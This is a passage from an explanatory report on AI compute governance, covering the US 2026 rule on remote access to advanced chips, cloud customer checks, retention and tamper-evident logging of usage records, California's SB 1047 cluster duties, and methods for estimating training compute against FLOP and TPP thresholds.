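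The rules could also drive customers to providers in other countries, since Fist accepted that foreign services could often replace American ones. The US government would then lose the revenue and its view of what the customer is doing, and Fist thought that keeping the customer might sometimes be better. Commerce promised to weigh the competitive harm and the burden on providers before ordering any cutoff. That promise offered little reassurance about the identity checks themselves, which would apply to everyone from the first day.

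The argument about competition is weaker when a government controls the chips as well as the cloud companies. A customer who leaves an American provider for a Malaysian one will probably still be using NVIDIA hardware, and US export law can still apply to that hardware abroad. BIS took this approach in 2026.

### Chinese companies renting in Southeast Asia

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of the chips, well above what the size of their economies would suggest. Companies headquartered in China couldn't lawfully buy the chips, but it appeared they could rent time on them elsewhere, and data centers opened in neighboring countries to serve them.

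An ordinary identity check would have shown that these customers were Chinese. A Chinese company that believes it is renting lawfully has no reason to hide behind a shell company, so the provider would have seen a Chinese name, address and bank on the first form. It would still have accepted the order, because no clear rule required it to refuse. But a government with access to the records would at least have learned which Chinese firms were renting compute and how much.

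National Law Review also suspects that some of the chips were physically shipped on to China, which the check would not have caught. A data center that ships out its own servers won't report itself, and its tenants' identity papers don't show where the servers are. Inspections and shipping records can detect such shipments.

The customers also had no reason to lie, so their openness is weak evidence of how well KYC would work under a ban. Once renting requires a license, a Chinese firm that can't get one has the same incentive as any other restricted buyer to go through a shell company, a reseller or a friendly developer.

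### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, in mid-November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule took effect on November 19. The rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had published in January 2025 and BIS had declined to enforce since May 2025.

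The new control applies to advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Anyone who exports them, reexports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a license if they know the items are going to a data center that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP (Total Processing Performance) is the US measure of a chip's capacity, and the aggregate is the sum over all the chips. National Law Review estimates that the limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS considers applications case by case, and none of the usual license exceptions apply.

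For a provider, measuring the amount of compute for this test is easier than knowing which customers to count. TPP describes capacity, so it doesn't matter how heavily the customer uses the chips, and the provider's allocation records show how many it has assigned. The accounts differ slightly on whether the access of several restricted customers is added together. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS as counting the access that "companies" within the rule receive, while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) refers to access for "a company". If their access is added together, twelve Chinese-owned tenants with a little over 1 million TPP each would put a data center over the limit. The provider would then have to trace the owners of fairly small customers as well as large ones, the burden that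 Egan and Heim's threshold would have avoided.

Capacity counts whether it is in one data center or in several "linked" ones. Holland & Knight explain that sites are linked if a physical or digital network joins them so that they operate as a single pool. An operator therefore can't lower its total by placing 8 million TPP in Johor and another 8 million in Jakarta and running them together. A customer who rents from two unconnected operators is harder to catch, since neither operator has a reason to know about the other.

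BIS also reinterpreted an October 2023 control that requires a license for chips "for an entity" with headquarters or a parent in the same countries. BIS considers a chip to be for such an entity if the entity is the data center's exclusive or primary remote user, meaning that it uses more than 50% of the total compute. For example, a data center with 9 million TPP that rents everything to one Beijing company stays under the new limit but fails the 50% test. If a data center with 200 million TPP rents 15 million to the same company, it passes the 50% test but exceeds the limit.

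#### What a supplier has to know

The rule removes much of the incentive for sellers to avoid its knowledge-based license requirement by not asking questions. Knowledge in US export law already includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. The new rule also requires a supplier to obtain information about the foreign data center's own KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. The information must cover whether persons in the restricted countries own or control any of the data center's customers, directly or indirectly. BIS included this to deal with companies that restructure or spin off a subsidiary to get around the rule.

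If the data center declines to provide enough information, the supplier must treat the refusal as a red flag. Unless the supplier resolves it before going ahead, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use. The same presumption applies if the data center is unable to provide the information, for example because local privacy law or customer contracts forbid disclosure, or because its operator sells mainly through resellers and has never asked who the resellers' customers are.

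This gives KYC an enforcement mechanism that the 2024 proposal lacked. Under that proposal, Commerce would have had to inspect providers' programs to find out whether they worked. Under the 2026 rule, a data center with poor records may be unable to buy chips. But the rule is much better at punishing missing information than at detecting false information, because a chip supplier sees only what the data center gives it and has no access to the tenants. Genuine documents about a shell company would look as convincing to the supplier as they did to the data center.

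The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, had already required recipients to check their customers rigorously as a condition of certain licenses, to prevent unauthorized remote access. The November rule applies this expectation to sales that would otherwise need no license.

According to Holland & Knight, the new control also covers access for an unrestricted customer that trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company. This addresses a developer that rents compute in its own name and passes on the resulting model. Read literally, it also covers a European company that rents chips in Malaysia and sells a Shanghai firm access to its finished model. The data center would have to know its customer's customers, and the chip supplier would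 have to know what the data center knew. An ordinary KYC check would not reveal that information, so the data center would have to ask for a contractual promise and rely on it.

#### Operators, existing customers and the 90 days

WilmerHale reports that the rule applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including operators who had no part in importing it. If a data center lawfully installed chips for local customers and later begins serving restricted companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs authorization. A supplier that ships chips without a license must warn the recipient of this requirement. These operators therefore need to recheck their customers to comply with the law. If a Chinese group buys one of their tenants, the tenant's existing capacity presumably starts to count toward the limit, even though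 no chip has moved and no workload has changed.

Data centers that were already serving restricted companies when the rule came out got a transition period. To continue, they must obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date, by February 17, 2027. Applying by then isn't enough, so an operator's compliance depends partly on how fast BIS works. WilmerHale found two gaps in the rule. BIS applies the deadline to data centers that provide "significant" computing power but doesn't define the word, although it seems to have the 12 million limit in mind. The rule also doesn't identify which prohibition the license would lift, given that the chips are already installed and the service is already running.

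#### The exclusion for recommender systems

No license is needed if the data center provides the compute only for a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The rule defines this as a tool that a company designs and uses only to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content to users. Shopping sites and social media feeds use such tools. According to WilmerHale, the definition excludes any system that generates new content.

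Verifying a tenant's identity can't establish whether it meets this rule, because the same accelerators that rank videos at noon could be training a language model at midnight, for the same tenant and on the same bill. The word "exclusively" sets a condition that the workload must keep meeting, but the exclusion relies on a report. To check that condition, a provider would have to monitor what the tenant runs. A large social media company would be the hardest kind of tenant to monitor, because it has a legitimate need for thousands of accelerators.

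#### Where the rule applies

The control, which several summaries call worldwide, covers data centers outside the United States but not those inside it. National Law Review observes that it restricts exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and that chips installed in the United States have undergone none of these. A Chinese company could therefore rent a cluster in Virginia without falling under the rule, but not in Frankfurt, even from an American operator, because the rule has no exception for foreign data centers run by US companies. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) likewise describes the control as applying to operators at data centers outside the United States.

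The 2024 proposal would have covered the cluster in Virginia, since it applied to US providers and their foreign customers. Without it, the stricter identity rules apply to the data centers that are harder for US officials to visit, and restricted companies have some reason to look for capacity in the US. This may have an advantage, because the government can easily subpoena a US provider and see the use it wants to control. But it can see only what the provider has recorded, and the November rule doesn't require a US provider to trace a customer's owners for a domestic rental.

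A separate part of the rule requires licenses for shipping chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. For the first five countries, recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports listing the parties, their ultimate parents, any further end users, and the type and number of chips. These reports give BIS something like a register of who owns the hardware in those countries, but not of who rents it.

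### Does the Bureau have the authority?

Export law gives BIS power over goods, software and technology, but a company in Shanghai can send a job to a server in Malaysia and get back the results without the chips moving. WilmerHale quotes BIS's earlier advice that providing computational capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user.

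The argument for the rule is that it regulates the chip, not the service. BIS has long restricted what buyers may do with controlled goods, and it can refuse a sale when the goods would serve a forbidden purpose. On this view, renting a chip to a restricted company is one such purpose. The argument fits new sales fairly well, since the supplier applies for a license before the chip is exported. It fits chips already in place less well, because BIS has to treat a new rental contract as a transfer of the hardware even though the machine stays in the same rack under the same operator.

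Critics can also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access through cloud services. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power. The House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. BIS's support suggests that it lacked the authority but doesn't prove it, since an agency may ask for a clearer statute even if it believes the existing one is sufficient. WilmerHale conclude that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. The announcement also described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale take as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it.

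The reinterpretation of the 2023 control is more open to challenge. BIS maintains that the words "for an entity" have always covered a data center that mainly serves a restricted company, and it advises companies to report their own violations. National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule didn't say this, and that operators built data centers on the understanding that such use wasn't covered.

BIS's own later statements give the objection some support. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarizes a May 2025 policy statement in which BIS treated a provider's training of AI models for companies headquartered in China as a warning sign of possible uses in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement itself tied the license requirement to knowledge of those uses. An exporter could reasonably have concluded that BIS's rules didn't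 restrict a Chinese retailer from training a shopping assistant in Johor. BIS could answer that the statement dealt with one set of controls and didn't rule out others. In guidance dated May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed licenses for chips intended for companies with Chinese parents. But the same guidance said that genuine data center operators who otherwise complied with the regulations didn't have to stop ongoing use.

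BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, about a month before the transition period ends, so operators with Chinese tenants have to decide whether to apply for a license and whether to report their own past conduct while it is still unsettled how much of the rule BIS had the authority to issue.

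## Keeping usage records

Besides checking who is renting its hardware, a provider can keep a usage record of what hardware each customer received and when, so that someone can look it up later. US export rules already push data centers abroad to document who their customers are. But an investigator couldn't determine from a list of customers which of them had enough hardware last spring to train a particular model.

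Heim and colleagues write that usage records could let governments follow how compute use is developing across the economy, link a cluster to a real company, and trace a model that has caused harm back to the people who trained it. Tracing is the most demanding use because the harm may come to light years after training.

### What a record would contain

If a customer rents 1,250 nodes with eight accelerators each, or 10,000 accelerators, for 90 days, the provider already has most of the information a regulator would want about the rental, though it may be spread over several systems.

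| Item | What providers generally have already | What a governance record would add |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, payment details, IP addresses | Verified owners, with the date and result of each check |
| Hardware | Type and number of machines on the bill | Number and model of accelerators |
| Start and end times | Billing times, to the second or the hour | Longer retention |
| Location | The data center that houses each machine | The site's address, attached to the customer's record |
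| Network links | The current network configuration | A saved copy showing which nodes could work together |
| Summary telemetry | Power, traffic and sometimes chip activity, for maintenance | Averages attached to the customer and the rental period |

The network entry would show whether the 1,250 nodes could have trained one large model together. A provider needs only the current configuration to run its network, so it might not keep earlier ones. On bare-metal servers, where the tenant controls the driver, the telemetry entry might contain only power and switch data.

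Cloud providers already share some customer records with outsiders, according to the privacy policies that Heim and colleagues read. They exchange data with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk, give some to vendors for marketing, and comply with enforceable government requests. They set retention periods based on the data's sensitivity and business or legal purpose, but records for governance would have to be kept after the business purpose ends.

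### What storage costs

A monitoring system might record nine counters for each accelerator, including its power draw, its temperature, and the activity of its cores and memory. If it takes a reading every second and stores each value in four bytes, one accelerator produces:

9 × 4 bytes × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 1.1 GB per year

Per-second readings from 10,000 accelerators come to about 11 TB a year before compression. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing that much data for a year costs about $2,700. Renting the accelerators for a year, at an assumed $2 per hour each, costs about $175 million. Seven years of readings would take up about 79 TB and cost about $19,000 a year to store. Storing one average per minute instead would make the archive sixty times smaller.

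Timestamps, chip identifiers and backup copies would add to these figures, and a log of every network flow could add much more. The survey *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* put the measurements from 100,000 GPUs at terabytes a day, whereas nine counters would produce about 0.3 TB. Even at several times the estimated volume, storage would be a tiny part of the cost of running the cluster.

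### How long the data last

Providers nevertheless delete detailed data quickly. In CloudWatch, which AWS customers use to monitor their machines, readings at intervals of less than a minute are available for 3 hours, one-minute readings for 15 days, five-minute readings for 63 days and hourly readings for 455 days, according to AWS's *GetMetricStatistics*. According to AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, CloudWatch merges finer readings into coarser ones as they age and deletes everything after 455 days.

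Under this schedule, on the last day of a 54-day training run like Llama 3's, one-minute readings would be available only for the final 15 days. Nine weeks after the run ended, only hourly averages would remain. These would still show that the hardware had been busy, but not the timing of individual training steps. The schedule applies to data that customers can retrieve, and AWS may keep internal measurements for longer.

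Google Cloud keeps logs of administrative actions, such as creating or deleting a machine, for 400 days, and customers can neither delete them nor change the period. Its other logs last 30 days by default, according to a blog post by the engineer kenzo0107 (2026). A similar AWS service, CloudTrail, lets customers view the past 90 days of account activity, according to the Tutorials Dojo training guide *AWS CloudTrail*. Customers can also save the logs to their own storage for as long as they like.

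A law could require providers to keep readings longer, since retention periods are policy choices, not technical limits. It would have to take effect before the training run of interest, because a provider can't restore readings it has already deleted.

### Records that don't match

A customer's history may be spread across several places, even within one provider. Google Cloud stores each project's required audit logs inside that project, and a large customer may have many projects. kenzo0107 lists searching across scattered projects and accounts as one of the two main reasons to centralize logs.

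Providers may mean different things by "utilization". NVIDIA's basic utilization figure is the share of time the GPU was running any program. Engineers also use the word for the share of the chip's peak arithmetic rate that a workload achieves. A GPU could be at 100% on the first measure and 35% on the second, so an investigator who combined figures from two providers that used different measures could be wrong by a factor of almost three.

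Heim and colleagues want providers to standardize their reporting so that a developer can't escape notice by dividing its work among them. A common format would have to specify the fields, units, time zone and averaging method. Creating one requires agreement among providers more than new technology.

### Making changes visible

A provider might want to protect a valuable customer by editing usage records before an investigator sees them. Tamper-evident logs are designed to expose such edits. They rely on hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short number. Changing one character produces a different number, and there is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same number.

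AWS offers this protection for CloudTrail. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* and AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* describe how it works:

1. CloudTrail computes a hash of every log file it delivers to the customer.
2. Every hour, it creates a digest that lists the log files from that hour and their hashes.
3. It includes the hash and signature of the previous digest, which links the digests into a chain.
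4. It signs the new digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the digest came from AWS and that nobody has changed it.

If someone deletes a CloudTrail log file, its name and hash remain in the digest. If they delete the digest too, the next digest still refers to it. CloudTrail also issues an empty digest after an hour without activity, so an investigator can distinguish inactivity from deleted records.

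The customer can, however, turn the protection off. In AWS's example, a customer disables validation at noon on January 2 and enables it again at noon on January 10. CloudTrail creates no digests for the log files delivered in between, and a new chain begins afterward. An investigator would see the gap but couldn't verify any logs from that period. A service disruption or a mistake in the storage settings can also look like tampering, because digests may arrive out of order and the chain may temporarily appear broken. A governance log would therefore need to be one the customer can't switch off, like Google Cloud's required logs, and its operators would need a way to explain faults.

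The larger weakness is that AWS signs its own records. CloudTrail uses a private key specific to each AWS region, according to AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation*. Signing protects the logs against intruders and the customer's employees, but not against AWS, which could in principle change last month's log, recompute every later hash and sign the new chain.

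A regulator could close this gap by collecting the latest hash every hour. If the provider later rewrote the log, the new chain would no longer match the regulator's copy. Each hash is 32 bytes, so a year of them would take less than 300 KB. The hashes would reveal nothing useful about the log as long as the provider mixed a secret random value into each one. Without that value, nobody could guess a record and check the guess against its hash.

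Even with this safeguard, the chain proves only that the record hasn't changed since the regulator received the hash. If a provider assigned 10,000 accelerators to a customer but recorded only 1,000, or left the customer out of the log, the chain would still be valid. To detect false or missing entries, a regulator needs evidence from another source. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks of providers and a registry of chip sales. If the registry showed that a provider owned 50,000 accelerators and its records accounted for only 40,000, the provider would have to explain where the other 10,000 were. Signed measurements from the chips could provide another check.

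### What the records give away

A competitor who saw that a developer had rented 10,000 accelerators from March to June could estimate roughly how large the developer's next model may be and when to expect it. Heim and colleagues consider the privacy problem manageable because frontier customers are companies, and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. This argument doesn't cover trade secrets, and access logs also contain data about the employees who log in.

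They suggest that regulators should normally be able to request only high-level usage data. For general policy, governments could use aggregated and anonymized statistics. But aggregation offers little protection at the frontier, where there are few customers. If only two companies in a country rent frontier-scale clusters, each can subtract its own use from the published total to find the other's.

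Foreign customers may also worry about what the provider's government will do with the records. Heim and colleagues point out that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese companies to assist intelligence work when directed. The longer a provider keeps detailed records, the more there is for a government to demand or a hacker to steal. A law could limit this risk by letting providers reduce readings to summaries after a few months, unless an investigator has ordered them to preserve the originals.

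### The duties in California's SB 1047

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster, including cloud providers, to keep records. The bill passed both houses in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The record-keeping requirement was in one section, while most of the bill concerned developers.

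The operator's duties began when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model". At first, this meant a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning such a model above lower limits. The operator needed written procedures to:

- obtain the customer's identity, contact details, source of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
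- validate this information and repeat the assessment before each use, if the customer repeatedly used that much compute
- retain the IP addresses from which the customer accessed or administered the cluster, with the date and time of each action
- keep appropriate records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request
- be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models

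Providers already had most of this information, so the main change would have been keeping it for seven years. The bill was much less specific about compute, and didn't list the number of accelerators, the length of the rental, the network links or any telemetry among the required records. An operator would have needed some of these facts to decide whether a customer could train a covered model, and might have kept them for that assessment. But two operators could have kept very different records and both complied. The shutdown clause required operators to be able to cut a customer off, but didn't specify when they had to do so.

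The bill also left some doubt about which clusters it covered. The machines had to be linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and have a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second. The bill didn't specify a number format. An H100's rated speed is about 10¹⁵ operations per second for 16-bit numbers, twice that for 8-bit numbers, and twice that again when the chip can skip certain zeros. Reaching the threshold could therefore take about 100,000, 50,000 or 25,000 H100s.

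For example, a cluster of 32,768 H100s would be covered only on the last of the three readings. Regardless of the reading, it could train a covered model in about five and a half months, based on Heim and colleagues' estimate that 60,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

To limit the loss of privacy, the California Legislature let operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of information that identified an individual. Operators faced modest penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for related violations. The maximum first fine was 0.05% of the $100 million minimum cost of a covered training run, although the Attorney General could also seek damages and a court order.

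Legislators introduced another frontier AI bill, SB 53, the next year. The summary by the California Legislature (2025) lists duties for developers and a plan for a public computing cluster, but no record-keeping duties for companies that operate clusters.

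## Measuring how much compute a customer has used

Cloud providers record how many accelerators a customer used and for how long, but legal thresholds are often set in FLOP. Compute accounting estimates the FLOP from these usage records. It measures the size of a workload, not its type, so a provider can do it without knowing what the customer is running.

### The basic estimate

The simplest estimate multiplies four quantities:

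C = n × t × P × u

A provider can estimate how much compute a customer has used with the formula C = n × t × P × u, where C is the total number of operations in FLOP, n is the number of chips, t is the time in seconds, P is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and u is utilization, the share of that peak the workload achieves. Billing records supply n and t, and the manufacturer publishes P for each number format, but the provider can't look up u. Chips run well below their peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. If the customer adds or returns machines partway through, the provider can apply the formula to each period separately and add the results.

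The estimate by Heim and colleagues that 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days assumes 34% utilization, but they don't give the peak speed they used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 989 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) for an H100, which is its rated speed for 16-bit numbers when it doesn't skip any zeros. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

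One chip: 989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

Chips needed: 10²⁶ ÷ (2.6 × 10²¹) ≈ 38,000

The 2024 figure is more than 50% higher. A customer would need 60,000 chips if utilization were only 22%, or if the chip's peak were about 630 teraFLOP/s. Heim and colleagues may have assumed a slower version of the H100 or allowed for downtime, but they don't show their calculation. A regulator who looked only for customers with 60,000 H100s would miss many who could reach the compute threshold. Oracle's largest cluster has 32,768 GPUs. If they were H100s, the cluster would need about 105 days to reach the threshold, whereas the 2024 figure implies five and a half months.

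### What the customer could have done and what it did

Heim and colleagues distinguish theoretical estimates of compute use from empirical ones. A theoretical estimate is based on the hardware the customer rented and shows what that hardware could have done. An empirical estimate uses measurements taken while the hardware was running, and comes closer to showing what the customer actually did.

The theoretical estimate needs only billing data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a taxonomy of monitoring methods, acknowledges that such data cover the core indicators a regulator needs, though only within a single provider. The estimate is an upper limit only if the provider assumes 100% utilization. Heim and colleagues suggest assuming an average utilization instead. This gives a more realistic figure, but an efficient customer could exceed it.

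For some customers, the upper limit on compute is enough to judge whether they crossed a threshold. The 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3 for 54 days could have performed at most 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic. A provider with only the bill could have ruled out a 16-bit training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on those machines, and concluded that the total exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP unless utilization was below about 13%. Measurements become important when plausible utilization rates could put the total on either side of a threshold.

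The most direct measurements come from performance counters inside the accelerator, which record how many instructions it has executed or how busy its cores have been. To estimate the compute used, the provider can multiply each chip's core activity by its peak speed and the time elapsed, then add up the results for all the chips. NVIDIA's basic utilization figure is no use for this, since it measures only how long the chip was running.

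Memory traffic gives a less direct estimate. The provider measures how many bytes the chip moves to and from its memory and multiplies that by the number of operations the workload performs per byte, which varies widely between workloads. A chip that moves 3 terabytes a second performs 3 teraFLOP/s at one operation per byte, but 900 teraFLOP/s at 300 operations per byte. Generating text for a single user is close to the first case, and training is closer to the second. A provider that doesn't know which kind of workload is running could be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

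If the customer doesn't share readings from its chips, the provider can still measure network traffic and power use. Traffic can show which machines worked together and how long each training step took, but not how much arithmetic the chips did between exchanges. Heim and colleagues recommend combining several measurements, since each alone provides limited insight. For example, if a customer is billed for 10,000 chips but power readings show that half of them sat idle for a month, the provider can lower its estimate of the compute used.

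### Converting the US export threshold

The US remote-access rule of November 2026 sets its limit at 12 million TPP. To find a chip's TPP, the provider multiplies its peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 has 989 × 16, or about 15,800 TPP, so the limit equals about 758 H100s, which matches National Law Review's figure. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the limit at roughly 760. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* reported that the older AI Diffusion Rule's cap of 790 million TPP per country equaled nearly 50,000 H100s, which also comes to about 15,800 TPP each.

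To get from TPP to FLOP, the provider divides by the bit length and multiplies by time and utilization. For 16-bit arithmetic over 90 days at 40% utilization:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 teraFLOP/s

750,000 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is less than a quarter of the EU threshold. A customer at the limit would take more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and over ten years to reach 10²⁶. The rule therefore applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as usable for frontier training, and notes that the limit is low enough to also cover large inference deployments.

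*Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, advises data centers to track the compute allocated to each group of related customers, which doesn't require estimating utilization.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

Utilization is usually the largest unknown. Heim and colleagues assume 34% in their example, while the European Commission assumes 50% in its own. Number precision matters about as much, since an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. The table shows how many H100s it would take to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days under different assumptions.

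| Utilization | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| 34% | 38,000 | 19,000 |
| 50% | 26,000 | 13,000 |

The number of chips varies by a factor of four, although every row describes a plausible training run. Large runs may also mix formats, using 8-bit numbers for most of the multiplication and longer ones where accuracy matters more. A provider then has to know how much of the work used each format.

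TPP largely avoids the precision problem, because halving the bit length while doubling the speed leaves the product unchanged. FLOP thresholds don't adjust for precision. The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their bit length. A developer who switches to 8-bit numbers may finish sooner, but about the same number of operations count toward the threshold. A provider that assumes 16-bit arithmetic would then underestimate the total by about half, if the chips reached the same share of their peak speed at 8 bits as at 16.

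Idle time makes estimates of compute use too high. A tenant may reserve a cluster for 90 days but spend the first week testing it and lose more time to broken machines. If the chips are working for only 80 of the 90 days, an estimate that assumes continuous use is 12.5% too high. Power readings can correct for much of this error.

Failed runs are harder to account for because the counters record every operation the chips performed, but only some of those operations contributed to the finished model. After a crash, a developer restarts from the last saved copy of the model and repeats any steps completed since that copy was saved. If a run goes badly wrong, the developer may abandon it and start again.

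Training software may also discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again when it needs them, a technique called recomputation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of substantial recomputation. Both numbers are correct, but only the second includes the repeated work. A regulator that treated the difference as evidence of cheating would accuse an honest developer.

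Power use is a poor measure of how much arithmetic a chip has done because it doesn't rise in proportion to performance. Moving data takes energy too, so a chip that spends most of its time fetching a model's weights from memory may draw considerable power while performing few operations. Heim and colleagues think calibrating the readings for each type of device could improve the estimate. The provider would run known workloads on a chip and record how much power each used. This would help only if the customer's workload resembled the ones in the calibration. Even if it didn't, a month of readings close to idle would rule out a month of heavy training.

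### Why the total is only an upper limit

A customer can divide its compute among several workloads, so the provider can't tell from the total how much went into the largest model. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, enough to train one model above the EU threshold or four equal ones below it. The provider would have to classify the workloads to find out which.

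The total can still rule out a large training run. If a customer used 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, no training run on those machines that year could have used 10²⁵. Larger customers can lower this upper bound by explaining what else they used the hardware for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method in which a data center's operator adds up its declared and verified uses and shows that too little compute is left for a prohibited training run.

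The 10,000 H100s provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose the customer can show that 20.5 million went to serving users. Even at peak 16-bit speed, the remaining 1.1 million could perform only about 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the EU threshold. Subtracting chip-hours works better here than subtracting FLOP, because if the customer subtracted the operations it performed from the theoretical maximum, the unused part of each chip's peak speed would look like spare capacity for a secret training run.

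*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of this method as medium. The arithmetic is easy, but the result is reliable only if someone checks the declared uses. If the customer mislabeled a training run as inference, the leftover compute would look reassuringly small.

The upper limit also applies only to work done on the provider's own hardware. A customer may download a model that someone else trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and use another 10²³ FLOP to improve it. The provider would see only the 10²³ FLOP. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an estimate of the resulting model's compute has to include the compute used to train the original model. The model's total under the guidelines can therefore be hundreds of times what the provider recorded.

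### Why the rate matters

A developer who wants to stay below a reporting threshold can train a model with one provider for a month, save the weights and continue with another. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is split evenly among three providers over 90 days, each counts about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would not report the run based on its own total.

To finish in 90 days, the customer needs an average of about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second at every provider. From that rate, any of the three could see that the customer was working fast enough to cross the threshold within three months, even though it left after one month. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate operations per second as well as total operations. A provider can calculate the potential rate as soon as it assigns the hardware, but the total crosses a threshold only after most of the training is over.

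A high rate may have an explanation other than evasion. A developer may rent a large cluster for a week to run a short experiment, and a chatbot company may need one to serve its users. Exceeding a rate threshold would work better as a reason to ask the customer questions than as a violation in itself. The threshold would also miss a developer who rented a smaller cluster for longer, but that developer's total compute use would keep growing with the same provider.

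Heim and colleagues see a separate reason to measure how fast a customer uses compute during inference. The compute a deployed model uses depends on how many copies are running and how fast they produce output. If the model can cause harm, these factors may affect how much harm it can do in a day, which can't be determined from the total compute used to train it.

### How the EU expects developers to count

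The European Commission's guidelines are for the companies that develop models, which the AI Act calls "providers". The guidelines offer two methods of estimating training compute. The hardware-based method uses the formula above with different letters. In one example, training a language model took 370,000 H100-hours. At 989 teraFLOP/s and an assumed 50% utilization, the Commission calculates about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

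The architecture-based method ignores the hardware and counts the operations the model itself requires. For many large language models, the Commission accepts this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, that it processes. The forward pass, which makes a prediction, takes about two of these, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. At that rate, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens needs about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so it needed about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to its training compute unless the amount of data is also known.

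The approximation works for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula overestimates their compute if a developer enters the full count. It also omits the computation that relates each token to the others in a long text. The Commission allows the formula if a model has many more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens it can take in at once. A model with a billion parameters would pass even if it could take in several billion tokens, so the test excludes almost no models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) also count complex architectures among the difficulties and see a need for standardized methods.

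Developers may use any method if they believe the true figure is within 30% of the one they report, and they must document their assumptions. A cloud provider that assumed 40% utilization would meet this standard if true utilization were between 28% and 52% and it made no other errors. The Commission's example would narrowly fail if the model had been trained at the 34% utilization that Heim and colleagues assume, because the true total would be 32% below the estimate.

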